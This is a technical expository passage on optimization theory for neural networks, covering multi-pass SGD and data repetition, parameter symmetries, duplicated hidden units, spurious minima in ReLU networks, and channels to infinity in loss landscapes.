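For some losses a single additional pass does severe damage. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, study losses that are convex and have bounded slope but may have kinks, over a bounded set of parameters. One pass of SGD with a step size of order 1/√n brings the excess population loss down to order 1/√n, the best rate that any method can guarantee for this class. From the end of the second pass onwards, the worst-case excess is of order

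1/(αT) + α√T,

up to a cap of constant size, where T is the total number of steps. The first term is large when the steps are too small to get anywhere. The second measures overfitting. With α = 1/√n and T = 2n, it equals √2 however large n is, so the second pass can destroy everything the first achieved.

The result depends on that step size. Choosing α = T^(−3/4) makes both terms equal to T^(−1/4), so two passes with small steps are safe, but the guarantee is weaker than for a single pass. Leaving constants aside, the bound on the excess for 10,000 examples is about 0.08 after two passes, compared with 0.01 after a single pass at the usual step size.

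The proof constructs a loss with about 512 parameters per example, in which each example penalizes a random set of directions. There are so many directions that, with high probability, at least one is penalized by no training example, although new examples often penalize it. SGD cannot move toward this direction during the first pass, because which direction it is depends on examples SGD has not yet processed. By the end of the pass, the parameters encode the whole training set, and a second term in the loss uses this information to move them toward the bad direction.

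This is a worst case, and Vansover-Hager and colleagues do not claim that neural networks behave this way. Their losses are convex, and they leave open what happens for smooth ones. Networks in the Deep Bootstrap experiments trained for up to 120 epochs with no such collapse in soft-error. The theorem shows that we cannot assume a few passes are harmless just because one pass is, even on a convex surface with no bad local minima.

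### How a second pass can find what the first misses

Reuse can also help, most clearly when the target makes L almost flat where training starts. Suppose the inputs x have d independent Gaussian components and the label depends on x only through one direction, y = g(w*·x), where w* has length 1. A single neuron with weights w has to find that direction. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, analyse one-pass SGD on such problems, with w also kept at length 1. The population loss then depends only on the correlation m = w·w*, which is about 1/√d at a random start in high dimensions.

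Their information exponent, k, is the order of the first nonzero derivative of L with respect to m at m = 0. Near the start, L is therefore about a constant minus c·m^k, with a slope proportional to m^(k−1). For d = 10,000, the starting correlation is about 0.01, so the slope is of order 1 if k = 1, 0.01 if k = 2 and 0.0001 if k = 3.

Ben Arous and colleagues prove that the number of examples one-pass SGD needs to find the direction is, apart from logarithmic factors,

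- of order d if k = 1,
- of order d log d if k = 2,
- of order d^(k−1) if k is 3 or more.

A rough count explains the last of these. Along w*, the gradient on one example averages about d^(−(k−1)/2), with noise of constant size. Detecting a signal of size s in noise of size 1 by averaging takes about 1/s² examples, which here is d^(k−1). For d = 10,000 and k = 3, that is about 100 million examples.

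Once m reaches some fixed positive value, the run stays close to gradient descent on L and needs at most about d more examples. For k of 2 or more, almost all the data therefore go into the initial search, during which the noise is much larger than the drift. One-pass training still follows L on average during this search, but its path looks little like gradient descent on L.

*The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) compares this with gradient descent that reuses one large batch. Its clearest example is the target g(z) = z³ − 3z, which has k = 3. In simulations with d = 5,000 and 15,000 examples per batch, a neuron that received a new batch at every step showed no correlation with w*. A neuron that received the same batch twice showed a clear correlation after those two steps, even though it had seen fewer distinct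 examples.

They call the mechanism hidden progress:

1. The first step adds to w a multiple of each training input, weighted by its label. For this target, labels and inputs have no linear correlation on average (the mean of y·z is 3 − 3 = 0, with z = w*·x), so w gains nothing along w*.
2. But w now contains a piece of every training input. When the neuron processes example i again, its response to xᵢ includes a term that depends on yᵢ.
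3. The second gradient weights each example by its label times the slope of the activation at that response. The product contains higher powers of the label, such as y³.
4. The mean of y³·z is 324, so the second step moves w towards w*.

Step 2 fails on a fresh batch because w contains no piece of the new inputs. The trick also fails for even targets such as z⁴ − 6z² + 3. Their labels are the same for z and −z, so no power of the label correlates with z. Dandi and colleagues prove that, for such targets, no fixed number of steps on a reused batch of this size finds the direction.

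The extra drift term from reuse is thus more than sampling error, because in this example it carries information about the target that the gradient of L lacks near the start. The network reaches a lower population loss by departing from the gradient of L. How much this helps depends on the step size. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) proves that, as the first step on each batch becomes smaller, the number of examples needed rises back to the one-pass figure, with abrupt transitions along the way.

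These exponents apply to an idealized setting in which all input directions have equal variance. *Fast Escape, Slow Convergence* (Braun, Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) studies variances that fall off as a power law, as they often do in images and text. The target is (w*·x)², the phase retrieval problem from the previous section, where training begins on a plateau even though L has no bad local minima. Uneven variances shortened the plateau but slowed the later stages, because directions with little variance take long to learn. Real data also contain many near-duplicates, and Dandi and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that even a nominal single pass then benefits from reuse. If so, the two kinds of training would differ less in practice than in the theory.

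### Repetition in language-model training

One-pass training looks most natural for language models, because the supply of text is so large. The standard scaling law for choosing a model's size and its amount of training text assumes that every token is unique. But in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) describe training for several epochs as "already widespread", because developers filter their text heavily and computing power grows faster than the supply of good text. They offer this as background, not as a measurement. Repetition is also uneven, because developers mix small, high-quality sources into the general text. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) points out that the longer the run, the more times such a source is repeated.

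*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) comes close to a Deep Bootstrap test on text. It trained a model with 0.3 billion parameters for 100 epochs on each of several datasets, the largest with 2 billion tokens, and for one pass over 200 billion fresh tokens. With larger datasets, the model could train for more epochs before fresh text had a significant advantage.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, made the comparison more systematically, with models of 23 to 361 million parameters and up to 16 epochs. They measured held-out loss, the quantity for which the image experiments had found the worst agreement. Of 140 runs with repeated text, 27 were within 0.002 bits per byte of a run on the same amount of fresh text. For the rest, the excess loss was close to

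0.0203 · z^1.07 bits per byte, with z = (R − 1) · d/n,

where R is the number of epochs and n now counts the unique tokens. A model with 300 million parameters that makes four passes over 6 billion tokens has z = 0.15 and an excess of about 0.003. If it has only 0.6 billion tokens, z is 1.5 and the excess is about 0.03. The ratio d/n also appears in the bound of Mei and colleagues on the gap between the two gradients, although that bound uses its square root and does not apply to these networks.

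Chai and Xiong also asked how many fresh tokens would have given the same improvement as the repeated ones. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to one half after four or five epochs for runs with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs for runs with 300. An often-quoted rule from 2023, a limit of about four epochs, fits the lower end of that range. With a fixed corpus, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

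Past that point, repetition wastes computing time and can also raise the held-out loss. In about a quarter of the cases Chai and Xiong could check, the repeated run ended with a higher held-out loss than a single epoch on the same text. Lovelace and colleagues include such harm in their scaling law as a penalty that grows with the number of repeats and with d/n. For 500 million unique tokens and a fixed computing budget, they tested the settings that their law and the standard law each predicted to be best. The standard law's settings, 700 million parameters and 10 epochs, gave a perplexity (the exponential of the loss per token) of 20.4. Their own law's settings, 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs, gave 17.7. Strong weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, cut the penalty by about 70%.

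When only part of the text recurs, the drift belongs to neither surface. Suppose that a share f of each batch comes from a small set that the run has already seen, and the rest is fresh text from the same source. The average step then goes against

(1 − f)∇L + f∇L_rep,

where L_rep is the average loss on the repeated set. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports experiments with f = 0.1. The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. At the largest scale, the worst setting reached only the loss that a run without repeats would reach with two-thirds of the computation. The formula suggests a reason. A very small set is soon memorized, after which its gradient is close to zero, and for a very large set L_rep is close to L. Sets of medium size can pull the parameters in a wrong direction for longer.

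The order of the examples can change the held-out loss even when the surface and the number of repeats stay the same. Chai and Xiong found that replaying each portion of the text several times in a row, instead of spreading the repeats over the run, raised this loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Both orders use the same examples equally often, so they have the same L_n and the same L.

For pretraining with one or two passes over most of the text, L describes the drift better than L_n does, provided that L means the population loss of the training mixture, in which developers have deliberately over-represented some sources. The evidence for this comes from published models of up to about 2 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest in use. The conclusion does not extend to sources that recur many times, or to fine-tuning after pretraining. According to *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling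 in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the developers of Olmo 3 fine-tuned it for two epochs on more than 2 million examples, and those of Llama 3 used "multiple epochs". From the second epoch on, the drift in such fine-tuning comes from L_n.

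## Why minima come in continuous families

The loss depends on a network's parameters only through the function they produce. If two settings w and w′ give the same output on every input, they have the same training loss on every sample and the same population loss under any distribution D. Flat directions that arise this way therefore remain no matter how large n becomes. The curve of minima in the abx network has a flat direction of this kind.

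Most of the other examples need only a network with one hidden layer of r units,

f(x) = a₁σ(v₁·x) + … + a_rσ(v_r·x).

Here vᵢ denotes the input weights of unit i, aᵢ its output weight, and σ the activation. A bias can be treated as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1.

### Rearranging weights without changing the function

The order of the terms in the sum does not matter, so swapping (aᵢ, vᵢ) with (aⱼ, vⱼ) leaves f unchanged. If all the units differ, r of them give r! settings with the same function, which is 3,628,800 settings for ten units. In a deep network each hidden layer contributes its own factorial. These copies are isolated from one another, so permutation multiplies the number of minima without making any of them flat. (It also means that anyone who wants to average two trained networks should first match up their units.)

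Some activations add further copies. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), changing a tanh unit from (a, v) to (−a, −v) leaves f the same. Sign flips and swaps together give 2^r · r! copies, or 48 for three units. Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, cite a theorem that, for tanh, every analytic map of the parameter space that preserves f is a combination of swaps and sign flips.

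ReLU units are different, because max(0, tz) = t · max(0, z) for every t > 0. The change

(a, v) → (a/t, tv)

therefore preserves f, and t can vary continuously. Each hidden unit has its own t, so a network with 1,000 ReLU units has 1,000 flat directions from this source alone. In a deep network, the same change multiplies all the weights into a unit, and its bias, by t and divides all the weights out of it by t. ReLU networks also have less obvious symmetries, according to Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, who add that for most other architectures nobody knows whether the list is complete.

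Larger families occur where two linear maps follow each other with no activation in between. For any invertible matrix G,

W₂W₁ = (W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁).

If the intermediate layer has h units, G has h² entries, and the family can have as many dimensions.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain such a pair in every attention head. The head compares two tokens, with vectors x and x′, using a key matrix K and a query matrix Q that shorten each vector to h entries. Their score is (Kx)·(Qx′) = xᵀKᵀQx′, which depends on the two matrices only through the product KᵀQ. Replacing Q by GQ and K by (G⁻¹)ᵀK leaves this product unchanged. For h = 64, that gives 4,096 flat directions per head. Many language models also rotate the queries and keys by angles that depend on the tokens' positions. The score then stays unchanged only if G commutes with these rotations, so the family is much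 smaller.

Mathematicians know all the symmetries of a simplified form of attention that omits the softmax step. Kohn states in *Neuromanifolds* that a typical function in this class has three. The first is the query-key symmetry. The second inserts a matrix and its inverse between the value matrix of one layer, which determines what the head passes on, and the query-key product of a neighbouring layer. The third rescales the matrices within a layer.

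### Redundant units

A tanh network has only discrete symmetries, yet its minima can still form continuous families. This happens when the network has more units than its function needs. Fukumizu and Amari describe the settings in which a network with r units produces a function that r − 1 units could produce:

- One unit has an output weight of zero. Its input weights and bias are then arbitrary, which gives k + 1 free dimensions for k inputs.
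- One unit has input weights of zero. It outputs a constant, and the output bias can compensate for any change in that constant, which gives two free dimensions.
- Two units have the same input weights and bias. They act as one unit, and only the sum of their output weights matters, which gives a line.

For tanh, two units with opposite input weights also act as one unit. Apart from these cases and their permuted copies, a tanh network cannot produce the smaller network's function.

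The loss is constant on each of these sets, for every sample and for the population, but the points need not be minima or even critical points. Suppose a unit with input weights u is silent, meaning its output weight is zero. The derivative of the loss with respect to that output weight is the average of ℓ′ · σ(u·x), where ℓ′ is the derivative of the loss on one example with respect to the network's output. Unless the network already fits perfectly, this average is nonzero for most u, so giving the unit a small output weight of the right sign lowers the loss. In contrast, splitting a unit into duplicates at a critical point does produce critical points.

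### Splitting a unit turns a point into a line

Suppose that a network with r units is at a critical point, and pick a unit with output weight a and input weights v. Fukumizu and Amari's construction goes as follows:

1. Add a copy of the unit with the same input weights v, and divide the output weight between the two, γa for one and (1 − γ)a for the other.
2. The two terms add up to aσ(v·x) for every γ, so the function and the loss stay the same.
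3. The derivative with respect to either copy's output weight is the average of ℓ′ · σ(v·x). This is also the derivative with respect to a in the smaller network, which is zero.
4. The derivatives with respect to the input weights of the two copies are γ and 1 − γ times the corresponding derivative in the smaller network, so they are zero too.

The share γ can be any real number, including negative ones and those above 1, so a critical point of the smaller network becomes a line of critical points in the larger one. Splitting a unit ten ways instead of two leaves nine shares free, which makes the flat set nine-dimensional. The argument holds whether the loss is averaged over a training set or over D, so these lines exist in both the training loss and the population loss.

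The construction also works in deep networks. *Embedding Principle of Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) states that the landscape of a network contains all critical points of all narrower networks. In convolutional networks, the number of channels takes the place of width. A follow-up, *Embedding Principle* (2021), proves that the same embedding works for any data, loss function and activation.

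Whether a point on the line is a minimum depends on what happens when the two copies move apart. Shift their input weights to v + (1 − γ)s and v − γs for a small vector s. The first-order effects on the output cancel, and the second-order effects change the loss by about

½γ(1 − γ) · sᵀBs, where B is the average of ℓ′ · aσ″(v·x) · xxᵀ.

The factor γ(1 − γ) is positive between 0 and 1 and negative outside that interval. If the smaller network is at a local minimum with only positive Hessian eigenvalues, Fukumizu and Amari's theorem gives these cases:

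| Eigenvalues of B | Local minima on the line | Saddles on the line |
|---|---|---|
| All positive | 0 < γ < 1 | The rest |
| All negative | γ < 0 and γ > 1 | The rest |
| Some positive, some negative | None | The whole line |

So two parameter settings can give the same function, yet one can be a local minimum and the other a saddle, only because the copies of the hidden unit share the output weight differently. Fukumizu and Amari proposed this as an explanation for plateaus in training. In their account, a noisy algorithm settles on the stable segment, drifts along it at random because the loss there is constant, and leaves when it reaches an end.

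B has one row for each input, including the constant input used for the bias. With a single input and no bias, B is a number, so a stable segment exists unless that number is zero. With more inputs, the eigenvalues of B must all have the same sign, which is a stronger requirement.

Experiments by Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, fit this picture. They trained networks with one to five hidden units, two inputs and no biases on one fixed regression task. They used between 100 and 1,600 random starts for each size and followed gradient flow until it converged. Between 10% and 30% of the runs ended on stable segments. The final networks contained duplicated units, and networks of different sizes ended at identical losses because they had learned the same function. Adding biases, which enlarges B from 2 × 2 to 3 × 3, removed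 almost all such endings. (Many other runs drifted along channels parallel to these lines, with ever-growing weights.)

The percentages come from a single target function and very small networks, so they are weak evidence of how often larger networks stop on such segments. But the theory is consistent with the result for biases. With several outputs or several layers, stability requires a second matrix to be exactly zero, and Martinelli and colleagues cite an earlier argument that both conditions are extremely unlikely to hold together in practice.

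But when the smaller network already fits the target exactly, ℓ′ is zero on every example, so B vanishes and the whole line consists of global minima. *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization* (2019), which allows several copies of a unit, also finds saddles under one condition and global minima in another case. With the squared loss, these global minima are singular as well as degenerate. Moving the copies apart by s changes the output in proportion to |s|², so the loss grows as |s|⁴, compared with |s|² in an ordinary valley.

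Label noise makes the population loss and the training loss differ here. If the smaller network outputs the average label at each x, the errors average to zero in the population, so B = 0 and the line consists of global minima of L. In a training set the errors do not cancel exactly, and B is a random matrix with entries of order 1/√n. The training loss still has a line of critical points nearby, but whether that line contains local minima or only saddles depends on the noise in the sample.

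### One spare unit joins the separate minima

Duplication also explains how isolated minima that differ only by a permutation of units can become connected. In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) assume that the target is a network with r units, that no narrower network reproduces it, and that its parameters are unique up to permutation. Under these assumptions, a network with r units has r! isolated global minima. They prove that adding one unit connects all these minima.

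Take a target with two units, A and B, and a network with three. Write (A, B, 0) when the first unit copies A, the second copies B and the third is silent. The global minima then consist of 12 pieces:

- Six pieces have one silent unit, since A, B and 0 can appear in any order.
- Three pieces have A duplicated: (A, A, B), (A, B, A) and (B, A, A).
- Three pieces have B duplicated.

Now suppose we want to exchange A and B in the first two positions without raising the loss. The silent unit can change its input weights freely, so let it take those of A. Next, move the output weight from the first copy of A to the new one, keeping their sum constant. The first unit is now silent, and its input weights can move to those of B. Repeating these straight moves gives the route

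If a hidden layer has a spare neuron, two other neurons A and B can swap places along a continuous path on which the network computes the same function, so the population loss stays constant. Writing 0 for a neuron whose outgoing weights are zero, the path is (A, B, 0) → (A, B, A) → (0, B, A) → (B, B, A) → (B, 0, A) → (B, A, A) → (B, A, 0). A neuron marked 0 doesn't affect the output, so its incoming weights can change continuously until they match those of A or B. Outgoing weight can then move gradually from the original neuron to the copy, as long as their sum stays fixed.

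The spare unit allows the other units to be rearranged, like the empty square in a sliding puzzle. For a three-unit target and a network with four units, the set of minima has 60 pieces, 24 with a silent unit and 36 with a duplicate. The example from Luo and colleagues described earlier, a line and two planes, has a one-unit target and a network with two units.

Şimşek and colleagues leave out linear and ReLU units, which also have the rescaling symmetry, but the abx network shows the same effect. With c = 1, a barrier of 1 separated its two branches of minima. With a second hidden unit, the network becomes f(x) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x. If a₁ = b₁ = cos θ and a₂ = b₂ = sin θ, the sum of the products is always 1, so the loss stays at zero while θ runs from 0 to π and the first unit moves from (1, 1) to (−1, −1).

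In deeper networks, one spare unit in each hidden layer is enough to connect minima that would otherwise be isolated. For example, if the target has two hidden layers of two units, a network of the same size has 2! · 2! = 4 isolated minima. With three units in each layer, the minima include a connected set of 12 · 12 = 144 pieces.

For networks with one hidden layer, Şimşek and colleagues also prove that the connected set contains every point where the population loss is zero. The proof assumes that inputs can occur anywhere in the input space and that the activation meets a technical condition, which the standard sigmoid and softplus do not. Using an activation that meets this condition, they trained 50 networks of ten hidden units on a target network with four. All 50 reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶, and each of the 500 hidden units was either a copy of a target unit or part of a group whose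 contributions cancelled.

The result assumes that a network narrower than the one being trained can represent the target exactly. Nobody knows whether this holds for photographs or text. If it doesn't, the duplicated points are mostly saddles rather than minima.

### Which critical points hold for every sample

Duplicated units give critical points on every sample for which the smaller network is at a critical point, whereas silent units give them only for certain input weights, which can depend on the sample. Zhang, Zhang and Luo (2025) base a definition on this difference in *Uncovering Critical Sets of Deep Neural Networks via Sample-Independent Critical Lifting*. When a setting of a wider network gives the same function as a setting of a narrow network, it is a sample-independent lift if it is critical for every sample for which the narrow setting is critical. It is sample-dependent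 if it is critical for only some of those samples.

*Geometry of Critical Sets and Existence of Saddle Branches* (Zhang, Zhang and Luo, 2024) gives a worked example. The narrow network is a single unit a · exp(v·x) with two inputs. The four data points are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with label 1, and (1, 1) and (1, −1), with label 0. The unit has a critical point at a = 1 and v = (−log 3, 0), where its outputs are 1/3, 1, 1/3 and 1/3, so the errors are −2/3, 0, 1/3 and 1/3.

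Add a silent unit with input weights u = (u₁, u₂). The derivative of the loss with respect to its output weight is proportional to

−2e^(u₁) + e^(u₁+u₂) + e^(u₁−u₂),

which is zero only when u₂ = 0. Every choice of u gives the same loss, but only those on the line u₂ = 0 give critical points.

A fifth example can change that line. Suppose its input is (2, 0), where the single unit outputs 1/9. If its label is also 1/9, the error is zero and u = (0, 0) still gives a critical point. If the five labels are instead 4/3, 8/9, 1/3, 0 and −8/9, the single unit is still at a critical point with the same a and v, but adding a silent unit with u = (0, 0) no longer gives one. That silent unit outputs 1 on every input before its output weight applies, so the point is critical only if the five errors sum to zero, and they sum to 4/9. Duplicating the unit gives a critical point for both sets of labels.

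With only the first four inputs, new labels could not move the line. The narrow unit has three parameters, so its critical point imposes three equations on the four errors, and these equations determine the errors up to a common factor. The fifth input adds another error and therefore a degree of freedom. For networks with one hidden layer, Zhang, Zhang and Luo prove that sample-dependent points of this kind exist when n is at least two more than the narrow network's parameter count.

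These silent-unit points are saddles whenever the loss is above zero. Moving u slightly off the critical line leaves the loss unchanged but makes the gradient nonzero, so points with lower loss lie arbitrarily close. Therefore, in a network with one hidden layer, a local minimum above zero loss that computes the same function as a narrower network must come from duplication.

Deep networks have sample-independent critical points that splitting does not produce. If a network has three hidden layers, an activation with σ(0) = 0 and no biases, and all weights in its first two layers are zero, then its output is zero for any third-layer weights. Every such choice of weights is a critical point for every sample, and the known embeddings of narrower networks produce only some of these points.

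Adding biases does not remove such sets. *The Critical Locus of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Cooper, 2020) describes a continuous family of critical points in deep networks at which the last weight matrix and at least two earlier ones are zero. The Hessian at these points has one positive eigenvalue and d − 1 zero eigenvalues. The family depends on the sample only through the output bias, which must take the value that best fits the labels.

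### Flatness that comes from having few examples

Cooper's earlier theorem shows that the parameter settings that fit a training set exactly typically form a set of dimension d − n, where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of training examples. The theorem does not rely on symmetry. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, cites it when linking high-dimensional minima to parameter settings that give the same output. But the settings in Cooper's theorem only have to agree on the n training inputs, and most of them give different outputs elsewhere.

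Very wide networks have flat directions of this kind even where they do not fit the data. Cooper's 2020 paper proves that if every hidden layer has more units than there are training examples, the level set through any critical point contains a flat subspace. For example, take a network with one output, 1,000 units in the last hidden layer and 600 training examples. The output layer has 1,001 parameters, counting the bias. Keeping the 600 training outputs fixed places at most 600 conditions on these parameters, so at least 401 directions change no training output. Each additional example reduces this lower bound by one.

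Zhao and colleagues construct a larger family. Consider a network with one hidden layer of h units, trained on n examples, where h is greater than n. If we keep the input weights of n units fixed, we can change all the input and output weights of the other h − n units freely, then adjust the output weights of the n units to restore the original output on each training example. For each output, this adjustment means solving n linear equations in n unknowns, which has exactly one solution if the matrix of the n units' activations is invertible. With 1,000 units, 600 examples, eight inputs and one output, the family has (1,000 − 600) · (8 + 1) = 3,600 dimensions.

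The adjustment works only for those 600 examples. On a new input the output generally changes, and so does the population loss. The linear model u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ with a single training example was a small example of this. Rescaling ReLU units, in contrast, gives a network with 1,000 hidden units 1,000 directions along which L itself is flat, for any n.

A zero eigenvalue in the training Hessian could come from a symmetry or from having too few training examples. Held-out examples can distinguish the two, because moving along a symmetry leaves the held-out loss unchanged, while moving within a family of minima that exists only because the training set is small will usually change it.

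## Local minima, saddle points and channels to infinity

One-pass training follows the population loss L on average, but it can still fail to reach the lowest loss. It may settle in a spurious minimum (a local minimum that is not global), slow almost to a stop near a saddle, or drift along a channel where the loss keeps falling towards a limit as the parameters go to infinity. More data does not remove these obstacles, because they are features of L itself.

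### Linear networks have saddles but no spurious minima

A deep linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, with no activation function in between. The abx network is the simplest example. In 1989, Baldi and Hornik proved that with two weight matrices every local minimum of the squared loss is global. In 2016, Kawaguchi extended this to any depth and width and showed that every critical point other than a global minimum is a saddle, as Furman and colleagues recount.

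A chain with one number per layer shows how this works. With three layers and the target x, the population loss is

L(a, b, c) = (abc − 1)²,

and its gradient is 2(abc − 1) · (bc, ac, ab). At a critical point, therefore, either the fit is exact or at least two of the three weights are zero. In the second case the loss is 1, and nearby it is about 1 − 2abc.

At the point (0, 0, c) with c nonzero, the Hessian has eigenvalues 2c and −2c, so the point is a strict saddle. At the origin, where c is also zero, every second derivative vanishes. Along the line (s, s, s), the loss is approximately 1 − 2s³ for small s, so it falls when s is positive and rises when s is negative. The origin is therefore also a saddle, but a degenerate one, and the Hessian there does not show which directions lead down. At s = 0.1 the loss is 0.998, compared with 0.98 in the two-layer case.

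The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* gives two limits of the linear result. First, the result applies to the squared loss but not to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Second, networks deeper than three layers can have degenerate saddles with no negative Hessian eigenvalue. (The three-weight chain already has such a saddle, which is consistent with the review if the input counts as a layer.) A more basic limit is that a deep linear network can compute only what a single matrix could.

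An older argument, meant to cover nonlinear networks as well, is based on a comparison between their loss surfaces and the energy of spin glasses, which are disordered magnets. It implies that in high dimensions poor local minima are exponentially rare and saddles dominate. According to the same review, the comparison assumes that certain variables are independent and that the parameters are redundant in a particular way, and nobody has verified either assumption for practical architectures.

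### ReLU networks can get trapped even with unlimited data

The population loss of a two-layer ReLU network can have spurious local minima even when the network can represent the target exactly. Safran and Shamir proved this in 2018, with a computer-assisted construction, for a student network trained to imitate a teacher network on Gaussian inputs. Each network sums the outputs of its ReLU units, with every output weight fixed at 1, so a student with at least as many units as the teacher can reach zero population loss.

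*Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* describes these minima for Gaussian inputs, where the loss depends only on the dot products among the student's and the teacher's weight vectors. Gradient flow on L therefore reduces to differential equations for those dot products, which a computer can solve without drawing any data. Runs from random starts end at a few distinct loss levels, and each level corresponds to a particular number of student units that point roughly opposite to a teacher unit.

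Such a reversed unit can persist because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z for every number z. Suppose one student unit points exactly opposite to its teacher vector and all the others are correct. The student's error is then −z, where z is the component of the input along that teacher vector. This error is linear, and the other units can cancel most of it. Each is active on half of the inputs, so if there are 16 of them, adding an eighth of that vector to each one contributes z on average. With 17 units in each network, the lowest spurious level is about 0.0125, compared with a loss of 0.5 without any correction. Once the other units have adjusted, starting to turn the reversed unit round no longer lowers the loss.

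The most complete counts come from Huang's (2026) master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Mean-Field Analysis of Loss Landscapes in Overparameterized Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*. Huang ran 10,000 random starts for each pair of widths, and the table gives the share of runs that reached the global minimum.

| Teacher units | Student with equal width (%) | Student with one extra unit (%) |
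|---|---|---|
| 8 | 86.1 | 99.7 |
| 10 | 66.4 | 97.3 |
| 15 | 21.8 | 75.4 |
| 19 | 7.4 | 44.2 |

The traps become more common as both networks grow, perhaps because more units can share the correction. With 20 units in each network, only 5.2% of runs succeeded. *Sharp description* tracks training from 1,000 starting points for the same teacher, using 20, 21 and 22 student units. With 20, most runs get stuck on the high-loss levels, and each added unit lets a larger share reach the global minimum.

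For a teacher with 17 units, it also breaks the results down by the number of reversed units:

| Reversed units | 17 student units (% of runs) | 18 student units (% of runs) | 19 student units (% of runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 29.1 | 2.1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 18.9 | 10.8 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 0 |

Adding one unit eliminated the simplest spurious minimum, but the one with four reversed units became slightly more common. Safran and coauthors had proved in 2021 that mild over-parameterization, relative to the teacher, turns spurious minima into saddles through the kind of unit splitting Fukumizu and Amari described. The spurious minima that remain are new arrangements that exist only in the wider network, rather than old minima with a silent unit added, so the splitting argument does not rule them out.

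The exact success rates are less certain than the trend. For ordinary gradient descent with 19 student units and 17 teacher units, one table in the paper gives 99.63% and another gives 77.50%. When the output weights were also trained, the success rates were 13.2%, 67.9% and 99.5% for 17, 18 and 19 student units, so fixing the output weights does not cause the traps.

Huang's test for a local minimum is also fairly loose. It counts a point as a minimum if the dot products have almost stopped changing at a loss above 0.001, so a very flat saddle could pass. But a student of equal width stayed close to such a point after a small random push to its weights, as it should at a minimum. The same fixed points govern one-pass SGD if the step size shrinks as the input dimension grows.

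These results disprove the general claim that L has no bad minima when the target is realizable. They do not show how often trained image or language models get trapped, since those models are trained on different inputs and targets and usually have far more spare units. Theorems about infinitely wide networks guarantee convergence to a global minimum, but they give little guidance on how wide a finite network has to be.

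### Channels to infinity

Some training runs never reach a minimum with finite weights. Martinelli and colleagues found channels along which the input weights of two hidden units become equal while their output weights grow without limit, one positive and the other negative. The two large outputs almost cancel, leaving a useful function that neither unit could produce alone.

The limit follows from a change of variables:

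1. Let v be the average of the two input weight vectors, 2ε the distance between them, and u the unit vector along their difference. The input weights are then v + εu and v − εu.
2. Let c be the sum of the two output weights and g their difference multiplied by ε. The output weights are then c/2 + g/(2ε) and c/2 − g/(2ε).
3. The output of the pair is (c/2) · [σ((v + εu)·x) + σ((v − εu)·x)] + (g/(2ε)) · [σ((v + εu)·x) − σ((v − εu)·x)].
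4. Now let ε go to zero with c, g, u and v fixed. The first bracket tends to 2σ(v·x). The second, divided by 2ε, tends to the derivative of σ(v·x) in the direction u.

The pair therefore tends to

cσ(v·x) + g(u·x)σ′(v·x).

The second term is a gated linear unit, which multiplies a linear function, g(u·x), by a gate, σ′(v·x). For the softplus activation, log(1 + eᶻ), the gate is the sigmoid, which runs from 0 to 1. With c = 0, g = 1 and ε = 0.01, the output weights are 50 and −50, and the input weight vectors are 0.02 apart.

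The terms proportional to ε cancel in this expansion, so near the limit the loss is about L₀ + hε², where L₀ is the loss at infinity and h is a constant. If h is positive, the loss falls as ε shrinks, and the lowest point of the channel is at infinity. Since the difference between the output weights is g/ε, the slope along the channel is inversely proportional to the cube of that difference.

Martinelli and colleagues searched for channels in 4,420 small networks trained from ordinary random starts. The networks had biases and smooth activations, up to 16 inputs and mostly one hidden layer of 2 to 16 units. The targets were a variant of the Rosenbrock function, a standard optimization test with a curved valley, and random functions of varying roughness. They counted a run as a channel if it met three conditions:

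- The norm of the parameters exceeded 1,000.
- At least two input weight vectors in the same layer pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine distance below 0.001.
- More than 90% of the size of each late update lay within the parameters that form the channel.

They report a substantial probability of reaching a channel on every dataset, and a higher probability for rougher targets. In networks with three hidden layers, channels formed in every layer, sometimes in several at once. Training losses in channels were similar to those at ordinary minima. Some channels involved three or more units and were flat in several directions.

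These channels are easy to mistake for flat minima. The loss barely changes along a channel, but the curvature in other directions increases, with the largest Hessian eigenvalue growing as 1/ε². Gradient descent with step size α becomes unstable when this eigenvalue exceeds 2/α, so it cannot reach an ε much below √α. The run therefore appears to have stopped at a minimum with finite weights and one nearly flat direction. A step size a hundred times smaller lowers the limit on ε only tenfold. A penalty on large weights also stops the run at finite weights, because beyond some point the penalty grows faster than the loss falls.

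To follow channels further, Martinelli and colleagues solved the gradient-flow equations numerically, but even this slowed once 1/ε reached a few hundred. They then alternated between halving ε by hand and letting gradient flow readjust the other parameters. The loss kept decreasing in proportion to ε², as the expansion predicts, and c, g and v settled at constant values. For general networks, this is strong numerical evidence, but not proof, that the minimum lies at infinity.

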